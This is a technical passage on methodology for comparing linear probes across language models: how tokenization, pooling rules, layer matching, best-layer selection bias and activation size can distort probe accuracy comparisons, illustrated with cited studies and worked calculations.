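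However, the last piece doesn't always represent the whole word. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of multi-piece words, the model didn't produce the right word, whichever layer the vector came from.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied why some splits fail. They took words that are normally a single token, split them artificially, and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's vector for the whole word. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted almost the same continuations as for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

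Across twelve decoders, the model assembled the word at its last piece, but the number of layers this took varied. Models with rotary position embeddings, which Pythia uses, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models with learned absolute position embeddings, which GPT-2 uses, needed 5 to 10. Words split into more pieces also took more layers. In Llama-2-7B, assembly was mostly complete by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. A probe on an early layer may therefore get a partly assembled word, and more often in a model whose tokenizer splits words more. Busigin and Pinter tested only artificial splits, so words that a tokenizer always splits may behave differently.

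For properties of whole words in decoders, the last piece is a sensible default, and the mean over pieces is a useful check. The last piece could be a poor choice for properties of the pieces themselves, such as spelling, because *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) finds that this position loses information about individual tokens in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each comparison should use the same rule for every model. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, and a ranking of models that holds under all of them is much more convincing than one that holds under a single rule.

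### Pooling over a whole text

When a probe classifies a whole passage, the same choice arises over hundreds of tokens, and the number of tokens can itself move the score. Suppose that a property shifts the activation at one token by $\delta$, and that each token has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same direction. Averaging over $n$ tokens shrinks the shift to $\delta/n$ and the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the separation between classes, in standard deviations, is

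$$\frac{\delta/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} .$$

If the property shifts every token by $\delta$, the mean also shifts by $\delta$ and the separation is $\sqrt{n}\,\delta/\sigma$. Going by Li and Subramani's averages, Pythia's tokenizer produces about 24% more tokens than Gemma 2's from the same words. That would lower the separation by about 10% in the one-token case and raise it by about 12% when every token shifts. Noise at neighbouring tokens is usually correlated, which makes the loss larger and the gain smaller. Tokens with unusually large activations can also dominate the mean unless one rescales each token's activation first.

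The best rule for selecting or combining tokens depends on the property and the layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probed Llama-3.3-70B for signs that a conversation could lead to serious harm. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets, most of them written by people. Probes that combined all the tokens did best, and last-token probes did consistently poorly. Attention was only slightly better than the mean, and the mean was best when training data were scarce. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), by contrast, the mean and the last token performed similarly in early layers, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65, and the last token generally did better in deeper layers, at about 0.8. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found no significant difference between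 the two for sentiment in three models, though it fitted the probe direction only to last tokens.

The choice of pooling rule can also change which model scores higher. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 pooling rules on three decoders and 17 properties of English passages, such as academic tone and toxicity. Average AUROC was 0.777 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.751 for Mistral-7B with last-token pooling, but 0.767 and 0.768 with mean pooling. Tokenization may not be the cause, because Agarwal chose each model's layer by its score with mean pooling (layer 31 in Llama and layer 16 in Mistral), and those layers may not work well for last-token pooling.

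A token limit can also cut the same text at different points for different models. At the average rates in the table above, a window of 512 tokens holds about 430 words with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 346 with Pythia's. (Ordinary text has more short, common words, so both numbers would be higher in practice.) If the evidence for the label comes at word 400, it will be in Gemma 2's input but not in Pythia's. Cutting every text at the same word or character avoids this, as long as the result fits in each model's window. Agarwal set passage lengths with Llama's tokenizer but used the same passages for all three models, so the text matched even where the token counts differed.

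### Finding the last token

"The last token" can also mean different things in different models. Chat models wrap each message in a template, so the last token is often a marker or a line break after the message. In a decoder, this can be a good place to probe because the activations there can contain information from the whole message, but it isn't equivalent to the last word of the same message in a base model. One tokenizer may also add an end-of-text token, or combine a full stop and a line break into one token where another uses two. If the software pads short texts on the right, the last position in the array may be padding.

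The simplest check is to decode the token at the chosen position into text for a few dozen examples in each model. This takes a few minutes and catches most of these errors. The comparison should then use either the end of the message in every model or the end of the template in every model that has one.

### Controls for word-level probes

Researchers should assign labels to words or character spans, not to tokens. They can mark where the target word starts and ends in the text, tokenize the full text, and select the tokens that overlap that span, using the character positions that many tokenizer libraries report. They should tokenize the word in its sentence because GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, and a word on its own may be split into several tokens when the same word in a sentence would not. If researchers label tokens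 instead, 1,000 words become roughly 1,190 examples in Gemma 2 and 1,480 in Pythia, and pieces of one word can end up in both the training and test sets.

The comparison should then report results separately by number of pieces. In the example with tokenizers A and B, this would show 0.90 for whole words and 0.70 for split words in both models. To get a single total, one can weight both models' results by the same shares of whole and split words, which gives both models 0.88 with A's shares and 0.82 with B's. This adjustment is imperfect because A and B split different words, and B's split words probably include more common ones. The probes' training data also differ, since out of 1,000 training words, A's probe has 100 split words to learn from and B's has 400.

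Repeating the test on words that are single tokens in both models avoids these problems, provided the training set also contains only such words. If the gap disappears, splitting is the likely cause. But words that are whole in both vocabularies tend to be short and common, so the result may not hold for rare words. Artificially splitting words, as Busigin and Pinter do, complements this test by measuring how much accuracy the probe loses when the same model receives the same word in pieces.

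Finally, each model needs a baseline whose only inputs are the number of pieces and the length in characters. Tokenizers split rare words, technical terms and names more often than other words, so a probe that seems to detect names might partly be detecting splits. If this baseline scores 0.75 in one model and 0.65 in the other, a similar gap between the real probes may well come from the tokenizers. A bag-of-words baseline, which uses the words but ignores their order, can detect shortcuts in the vocabulary of the texts. Another option is to remove the shortcut from the data, as Kaplan and colleagues tried to do by building their nonwords from the pieces of real words.

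## Matching layers when networks differ in depth

Once the tokens match, no choice of layer is obviously right when the models have different numbers of layers. Larger models aren't always deeper. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, while the smaller Pythia-410M has 24. Layer 12 is therefore halfway through the 410M model but three quarters of the way through the 1B model. A graph of layer-12 scores by model size would compare a late layer of the 1B model with the middle layers of the 410M and 1.4B models, which might be enough to cause a bump or dip at 1B.

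### Six ways to pair layers

The table applies six common rules to these two models, counting the embeddings as layer 0.

| Rule | 410M | 1B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | Layer 12 | Layer 12 | A computation takes the same number of layers in every model |
| Same relative depth | Layer 12 | Layer 8 | Computations stretch in proportion to the number of layers |
| Last layer | Layer 24 | Layer 16 | The property survives to the output equally well in every model |
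| Best layer | Highest score | Highest score | Only the peak matters, wherever it lies |
| Average over layers | 0 to 24 | 0 to 16 | Every layer counts equally |
| Learned weighted mix | 0 to 24 | 0 to 16 | One weighted sum can combine the layers, and their activations have similar sizes |

Matching layers by index makes sense for a computation that needs a fixed number of steps. Assembling a split word may be one, since it took 1 to 5 layers in the decoders with rotary embeddings that Busigin and Pinter tested. Matching by index works worst near the top, because layer 16 is the last layer of the 1B model, while the 410M model has eight more layers after it.

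Relative depth is a layer's index divided by the number of layers, $\ell/L$. The classic evidence for matching layers by relative depth comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which compared 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. The layers that mattered most for a given task sat at roughly the same relative depth in both, which Tenney et al. called a "stretching effect". The two models share a training corpus and objective, so the result supports using relative depth within a family such as Pythia more than between families.

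Models with different numbers of layers share only some relative depths. Models with 16 and 24 layers line up only at eighths, so layers 2, 4 and 6 of the 1B model correspond to layers 3, 6 and 9 of the 410M model. Models with 16 and 36 layers line up only at quarters. At other depths, one can interpolate between the scores of the two nearest layers. It's also easy to be off by one, because software often returns the embeddings as the first entry in its list of layers. The last entry may already have passed through the model's final normalisation.

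### Three models with the same depth

Even when two models have the same number of layers, which one scores higher can depend on the layer probed. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh et al., 2021) compared BERT with two other encoders, XLNet and ELECTRA. All three have 12 layers and a hidden width of 768, but they were trained on different tasks. BERT fills in masked words, XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA detects words that another network has replaced.

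One of the probing tasks was to name the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its object. The score is compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the model, divided by the number needed with one layer and a probe. A higher score is better. The first four rows of this table come from their layer-by-layer results, and the last row is the average of those results.

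| Layer rule | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 10.75 | 13.18 | 10.97 |
| Layer 6 | 14.45 | 14.13 | 14.42 |
| Last layer | 11.06 | 7.26 | 13.62 |
| Best layer | 15.25 (layer 8) | 14.13 (layer 6) | 16.15 (layer 8) |
| Average of layers 0 to 12 | 12.02 | 11.54 | 13.03 |

XLNet leads by a fifth at layer 3, the three models are nearly tied at layer 6, and ELECTRA leads under every other rule for choosing layers. The models have the same depth, so matching by index and matching by relative depth give the same pairs, and neither rule stops the ranking from depending on the layer chosen. The differences are largest at the last layer, where BERT's compression is 52% higher than XLNet's. It is only 8% higher when each model uses its best layer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the final layers of BERT and XLNet lose some grammatical information because they have to recover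 the identity of individual words, while ELECTRA's task needs context through the last layer. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the three models also differ in other ways.

Averaging probe accuracy over layers can favour deeper models. If a probe scores 90% at every layer except the last four, where it scores 50%, its average is 80% in a 16-layer model and 83% in a 24-layer model, because the four poor layers are a smaller share of the deeper model. This may affect some published averages. In a study of 25 models, Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. Averaged over layers, linear probes got 63% of nouns right in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), 69% in GPT-2 Large (36 layers) and 71% in GPT-2 XL (48 layers). Accuracy on this task generally falls towards the later layers, so part of the rise might come from the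 fall taking up a smaller share of the layers in deeper models. Hidden width also grows with depth in these models, so we can't tell from the averages alone how much of the rise comes from averaging.

### Why the best layer's score is too high

Comparing each model's best-scoring layer works even if the property is easiest to read at different depths in different models. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true value, and this can favor deeper models because they have more layers to choose from.

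Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 75% at every layer and that the test set has 500 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} = 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. If the errors at $m$ layers were independent and roughly normal, the best measured score would on average exceed the truth by $a_m\sigma$, where $a_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. This is 1.27 for 6 layers and 2.12 for 36.

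Errors at real layers are correlated because the layers are tested on the same items, and an ambiguous sentence is likely to be hard at every layer. If the errors at every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The last column uses $\rho = 0.8$, chosen only for illustration.

| Model | Layers | Excess if independent (points) | Excess if correlation is 0.8 (points) |
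|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The figures for independent layers are upper limits. With them, the 12B model leads the 70M model by 1.6 points from depth alone. The 410M model also gets a slightly larger bonus than the 1B model, so the bias doesn't always favour the larger network. The bias is greatest when many layers are about equally good. If one layer is ten points better than the rest, it will nearly always have the highest score, and that score will be about right.

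All layers also tie when none of them represents the property. At a true accuracy of 50%, the best of 36 independent layers would average 54.7% and the best of 6 would average 52.8%. On a graph by model size, this difference could look like the property starting to emerge with scale. Checkpoints of one model have the same number of layers, so the bias mostly cancels between them, but it can still change if the layers' scores spread out during training.

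A deeper model has more layers to choose from, so its best probe score is more likely to be inflated by chance. To correct for this, the labelled examples can be divided into a training set for the probes, a validation set for choosing the layer, and a test set for scoring only that layer. The test score is then an unbiased estimate for the chosen layer, which may be slightly worse than the true best layer. A deeper model can still score higher if it has a better layer.

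McKenzie and colleagues followed a version of this procedure. They picked layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part of the training data, and used it for all their main probes. They chose the layer without using test scores, but they used an early probe design, so it may not be ideal for the later ones. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* excludes an older sweep of Pythia checkpoints because its best layer was picked by test accuracy. The paper also warns that nobody can check how its OLMo-2 sweep picked layers, because the probing code is missing from the release.

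### Learned layer weights

A probe can also take all the layers at once and learn how much of each to use. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe the vector

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a_k}},$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The numbers $a_\ell$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ train together with the probe. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to one, and Tenney and colleagues took a larger weight as evidence that the layer held more information about the task.

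This interpretation fails when layers differ in the length, or norm, of their activation vectors, as they often do because each layer adds to the stream. Suppose vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long as those at layer 10, and the probe does best when both layers contribute equally. The weights must then be 0.91 for layer 0 and 0.09 for layer 10. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that nearly all the information was in layer 0.

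Toshniwal and colleagues found a large learned weight on XLNet's embedding layer and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on that layer to tell which expressions refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues later measured norms on 500 sampled tokens, averaged over three runs, and found that this layer's norms were far smaller than those of XLNet's other layers, while BERT's were about the same in all layers. The large weight may therefore have only compensated for short vectors. On grammatical relations, the embedding layer had the lowest compression of any XLNet layer, at 5.01. That is a different task, so it doesn't prove Toshniwal and colleagues wrong, but it does show that the weight is poor evidence of how much XLNet relies on the layer.

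Rescaling every layer to the same norm before mixing reduces the problem, and Fayyaz and colleagues report results with this change in an appendix. For their main comparison, they dropped the mixing weights and trained a separate probe on each layer, scored by description length. Each layer's score then doesn't depend on the other layers.

Normalising leaves other difficulties. The weights are fitted on training data, so, as *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out, they don't indicate which layers matter on unseen examples. In a residual stream they also overlap. If layer $k$ adds the vector $u_k$, then $h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$, and the mix (leaving out $\gamma$) becomes

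$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{\ell=k}^{L} s_\ell\Big)u_k .$$

In a mixed probe, the embedding always has a weight of one, and what layer 3 adds always counts at least as much as what layer 20 adds, because a large weight on layer 20's output brings in everything the first 20 layers added. This doesn't hold exactly for BERT, which normalises after each addition. The average weight also depends on depth. It is 0.059 for the 17 positions in Pythia-1B and 0.040 for the 25 in Pythia-410M, so equal weights in the two models don't mean equal importance. The held-out accuracy of a mixed probe is still a reasonable measure of what one can read from the layers together.

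### Summarising layers in one number

To compare where a property is readable, researchers often reduce the scores at all layers to a single position. If $c_\ell$ is the score or weight at layer $\ell$, the centre of gravity is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, c_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} c_\ell}.$$

Tenney and colleagues computed the centre of gravity from learned weights, and Fayyaz and colleagues from compression. If every layer of an $L$-layer network scores the same, the centre is at $L/2$, so adding layers moves it up even when nothing else changes. Li and Subramani recently found nearly flat curves in models with 12 to 48 layers, where linear probes for English inflection, such as singular or plural, stay at about 90% accuracy or above throughout. The centre of gravity would be near layer 6 in GPT-2 Small and layer 24 in GPT-2 XL. Dividing by $L$ gives about 0.5 in both,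 and Li and Subramani likewise plot their results against relative depth.

Even in relative terms, the centre changes little when the curve changes, because any score shared by all layers pulls it towards the middle. For the grammatical relations above, the centre is 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA, all close to the midpoint of 6. Subtracting each model's layer-0 score first gives 6.2, 7.0 and 7.4, which doubles the spread. BERT and ELECTRA have the same best layer, so the difference between their centres comes from ELECTRA's higher scores after the peak. A report should state whether layer-0 scores were subtracted, and the same rule should apply to every model.

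The expected layer asks how much each additional layer helps. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of mixed probes, the first on layer 0 alone, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the change in score when layer $\ell$ joins, then

$$\bar{\ell}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}.$$

In the 24-layer BERT, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from simple cues. The two quantities therefore measure different things, and a comparison between two models has to use the same one for both.

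The expected layer is also sensitive to small losses near the top. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop in the last one or two layers, probably from overfitting. If a probe gains 10 points at layer 4 and loses 1 point at layer 24, the expected layer is $(40 - 24)/9 = 1.8$, although the whole gain came at layer 4. In a 12-layer model with the same gain at layer 4 and the 1-point loss at layer 12, it would be $(40-12)/9 = 3.1$.

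The onset layer is the first at which the score passes some threshold, such as 90% of its peak or a fixed margin over chance. Onset moves in whole layers, and one layer is 6% of the depth of Pythia-1B and 4% of Pythia-410M, so smaller differences in relative onset are not meaningful. A false onset is also more likely in a network with more layers. If the threshold is two standard errors above chance, a layer with no signal passes it 2.3% of the time. The chance of at least one such false pass is 32% for 17 independent positions and 44% for 25. Requiring two or three consecutive layers above the threshold makes a false onset less likely.

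### When the best layer moves during training

The layer at which a property is easiest to read can also differ between checkpoints. In that case a probe fixed at one layer may show a decline even though the property has become more readable elsewhere, as in this invented 24-layer model:

| Layer | Step 1,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 12 | 65% | 78% | 86% |
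| 18 | 60% | 70% | 82% |

At layer 6 the property seems to fade after step 16,000, even though the best score across layers rises from 72% to 80% to 86%. Choosing the layer on validation data from only the final checkpoint doesn't fully solve this. It would select layer 12, where the score rises by 21 points over training, while the best score at each checkpoint rises by only 14. The rule favours the end of training because it picks a layer that does well there and may do poorly earlier.

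Fine-tuning shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then repeated the probes. In XLNet, compression for grammatical relations fell from 7.26 to 3.08 at the last layer but only from 14.13 to 13.54 at the best one. Someone probing only the last layer could have concluded that fine-tuning had erased most of the grammatical information, when nearly all of it was still easy to extract at layer 6. BERT lost less at its last layer, and its best layer moved from 8 to 7.

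Probing only the last layer can also hide an increase in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* measured a gap between the best and last layers that widened at each of seven checkpoints and reached 32 points. Accuracy at the last layer ended at about 38%, so the best layer was near 70%. That gap is too large to be explained by a selection bias of a few points. A second implementation in the same paper picked one layer on separate trials, kept it for all checkpoints, and measured a rise from 26% to 97%. In the main sweep, accuracy at the fixed middle layer ended between 65% and 71% in the three larger models, including Pythia-1.4B. The two implementations share no analysis code, so the difference between their results may not come from the choice of layer alone.

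Probing every layer at every chosen checkpoint shows such shifts. Li and Subramani did this for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B and plotted the results as heat maps of layer against checkpoint. Probes could recover inflection at nearly all layers from the earliest checkpoints. Accuracy on lexemes was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards, and it was also lower in deeper layers. Selectivity, which is probe accuracy minus accuracy on randomly assigned labels, rose gradually over the same period, so the fall in accuracy isn't good evidence that the models were losing information about lexemes.

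The full grid is usually practical to compute, because a single run of the text through a model produces the activations for all its layers. Twenty checkpoints each of the 410M and 1B models need 840 probes, counting those on the embeddings. Grids that compare sizes should use relative depth on the layer axis and the same colour scale.

A researcher can find a pleasing trend in the grid in many ways, so they should fix one layer rule for the main result before seeing any test scores. To test whether a property is linearly readable anywhere in the model, a good rule is to pick the layer on validation data separately for each model and checkpoint. A fixed relative depth is better for studying one part of the network, such as the midpoint. If the 410M model leads at half depth but the 1B model leads when each is probed at its best layer, the ranking depends on the layer, and the report should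 include both results.

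## Correcting for activation size

Two layers at the same relative depth can have activations of very different sizes, and so can one layer at two checkpoints. The best measure of size for this purpose is the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's coordinates:

$$\mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

The length $\lVert h\rVert$ is a poor measure for comparing activation size across models because it grows with hidden width even when no coordinate gets larger. If every coordinate has a magnitude of about 1, a vector's length is about 23 in Pythia-70M and 72 in the 12B model, but its RMS is about 1 in both.

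### Why activations grow with depth

In most current language models, including Pythia, each layer normalises its input before using it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write this "pre-norm" design as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The normalisation rescales only the copy that the layer reads, and nothing shrinks the residual stream itself. If the layer adds the vector $u_\ell$, then

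$$\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2 + 2\,h_{\ell-1}^\top u_\ell + \lVert u_\ell\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is always positive, so the stream gets longer unless the layer's output points fairly strongly against it. If all outputs have the same length, the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers when each output is perpendicular to the stream, and in proportion to the number of layers when each points in the stream's direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes proportional growth early in training, when the layers' outputs point in about the same direction as the original embedding. According to *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), activations in pre-norm models often grow even faster, exponentially with depth, which requires later layers to add longer vectors.

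Activation size also depends on a model's design. Post-norm models normalise the stream after each addition, which keeps its scale regulated at every depth, as *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo-2 normalises what each attention and feedforward block adds to the stream. The model does not normalise the stream itself, so its activations can still grow. Activation size can differ greatly even between models with the same number of parameters. *LayerRoPE* (2026) introduces a method that changes how strongly each layer reads from and writes to the stream. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model that normalises both the input and the output of each block, the method increased the variance of the final activations 94-fold, and so their RMS nearly tenfold.

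A difference in activation size may have very little effect on the model's computation. McClendon and colleagues point out that a pre-norm layer receives a normalised input, so its output depends far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its length. A probe on the raw stream receives the activations without this normalisation.

### Growth of weights and growth of activations

Early research on how size changes during training mostly studied the weights. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the full parameter vector at 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The length grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps doubled it. Parameters grew faster in later layers.

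Activations don't always grow during training, and neither do weights. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) ran 500 documents through the checkpoints of OLMo 7B 0724 and found that weights and activations both shrank over pretraining. Only the final layer's activations levelled off. Merrill suggests that weight decay, the learning rate schedule, the optimizer or model size might explain the difference from T5.

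McClendon and colleagues tested one of these explanations, weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step. They continued training a small model in several ways from a checkpoint where its activations were near their largest. The median size of a coordinate kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on a falling schedule. These measurements come from the token with the largest activations, so ordinary tokens may behave somewhat differently.

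Weights can even grow while activations shrink. In another run, the weights that write to the largest coordinate grew from 10.8 to 11.5 in length, but the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation itself shrank by about a fifth.

Activation size doesn't follow a simple rule in Pythia either. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest values in the residual stream rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. The feedforward weights peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then shrank, but less so in larger models. Researchers therefore can't infer activation size from a checkpoint's step number or weights, and should measure the RMS at every layer and checkpoint they compare.

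### What size does to the penalty and the step size

If every activation at one checkpoint is $c$ times its counterpart at another, the matching probe has weights $w/c$ in place of $w$, and the L2 penalty on them is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left\lVert \frac{w}{c}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

so the same $\lambda$ now acts as $\lambda/c^2$ would have acted before. If the RMS rises eightfold, a fixed penalty becomes 64 times weaker.

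A linear regression with one input shows how much this can matter. If the input has mean zero and RMS $s$, and the loss is half the mean squared error plus $\lambda w^2/2$, the penalty multiplies the best weight by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this factor is 0.91 at an RMS of 1 but only 0.14 at an RMS of 0.13. If the probe has only one input, shrinking its weight doesn't change how it ranks the examples, but with many inputs the penalty shrinks some weights more than others, which can change the ranking. Larger activations may therefore raise a probe's score by weakening a penalty that was too strong, or lower it by letting the probe overfit.

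Size also changes how fast a probe trains. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss (without the penalty) with respect to $w$ on the old activations, and let $v = w/c$ be the matching weights on the new ones. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $v$ is $c\,g$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by $-\eta c\,g$, which in terms of the old weights is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\,c^2 g .$$

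Under gradient descent, the effective step size grows by a factor of $c^2$. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which cancels the factor of $c$ in the gradient. Each coordinate of $v$ then moves by about $\eta$ regardless of $c$, so each coordinate of $w = cv$ moves by about $c\,\eta$. An eightfold increase in activation size therefore makes the effective step 64 times larger under gradient descent and about 8 times larger under Adam.

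With a fixed step size and number of steps, a probe on small activations may be undertrained, and gradient descent on large activations may overshoot and diverge. Training to convergence removes this effect if the probe has a weight penalty. Without one, a logistic probe that can separate its training examples perfectly never converges, because larger weights always lower the loss. The result then depends on when training stops.

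### The penalty also depends on width

Standardisation shifts and scales each coordinate to have mean zero and variance one on the training data. This makes the RMS about 1 in every model, but the vectors still have length about $\sqrt d$, and the effect of the penalty can still depend on width.

Imagine that a property shifts all $d$ standardised coordinates by the same amount $a$, and that the probe needs this shift to change its output by $u$. Equal weights of $u/(da)$ achieve this, and their squared length is

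$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = d\left(\frac{u}{da}\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{d\,a^2}.$$

Pythia-12B is ten times as wide as Pythia-70M, so if $a$ is the same in both models, the penalty on the same change in output is ten times smaller in the 12B model. The penalty is smaller because many small weights have a smaller squared length than one large weight with the same total effect.

The advantage disappears if the property shifts only one coordinate, because the probe then needs a weight of $u/a$ on that coordinate at any width. It also disappears if the signal in each coordinate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as the model gets wider, because $d\,a^2$ then stays constant.

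Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't solve the problem. It divides each coordinate by about $\sqrt d$, which makes the penalty $d$ times stronger. For a property that shifts every coordinate by the same $a$ in both models, this cancels the wider model's advantage. For a property encoded in a single coordinate, it makes the penalty ten times stronger in the 12B model than in the 70M model. No fixed scaling rule makes the penalty equal across widths for every property, so each model needs its own value of $\lambda$.

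### A training trend that was mostly activation size

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents an apparent trend produced mostly by changes in activation size. Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The main probe separated sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman", using the mean activation over each sentence. Its accuracy was about 94% at step 4,000 and hardly changed after that.

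To see whether the representation was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations until the trained probe failed. The critical noise is the smallest noise level that brings accuracy below 60%:

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal S : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the probe $f_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal S$ is a list of noise levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before. A high value means the probe tolerates a lot of noise.

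Only noise along the probe's weight vector affects its output. If a correctly classified example lies at distance $r$ from the probe's decision boundary, it stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $4r$. The critical noise is therefore roughly four times the typical distance to the boundary. Multiplying every activation by $c$ multiplies both those distances and the critical noise by $c$, even if the probe rescaled to match makes the same predictions.

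The table shows accuracy and raw critical noise, averaged over all layers and over groups of early, middle and late layers.

| Step | Accuracy | Mean | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
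| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Activation RMS in this model rises from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, so the same noise is about eight times larger relative to an early layer's activations. That may be part of why late layers seem much more robust than early ones. The whole network also seems to become more fragile after step 10,000.

Reblitz-Richardson then scaled the activations to an RMS of 1 at every layer and checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. Both patterns mostly disappeared. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean critical noise rose from 13.8 to 15.0 with scaled activations, whereas it had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7 with raw ones. The ratio of late to early layers, which had been as high as 14.7, stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. For a second probe, which covered moral judgements that depend on several words, critical noise fell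 from 6.6 to 1.8 with raw activations but rose from 4.1 to 5.9 with scaled ones.

Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining twofold difference between layers is real. Layers also differ in how their variance is spread over directions, which a single scale factor can't correct. Testing for that would require whitening. Raw critical noise still shows how much absolute noise a particular probe can tolerate.

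### Comparing one layer across checkpoints isn't safe either

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that activation size distorts only comparisons between layers. On this view, raw critical noise is safe for comparing one layer across checkpoints or matched layers across architectures.

The study's own results contradict this. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell by a factor of three to six in all three groups of layers. The mean covers the same 16 layers at every checkpoint. If each layer's activations had kept their size, dividing by the RMS would have divided that layer's critical noise by the same number each time, and the normalised mean would have fallen by a similar factor. Instead, it rose slightly. The coarse list of noise levels and the retraining of the probes add some error, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The ratio of the raw mean to the normalised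 mean fell from 1.33 to 0.31, which suggests that activations at a typical layer shrank to about a quarter of their earlier size. Merrill also saw activations shrink in an earlier OLMo model.

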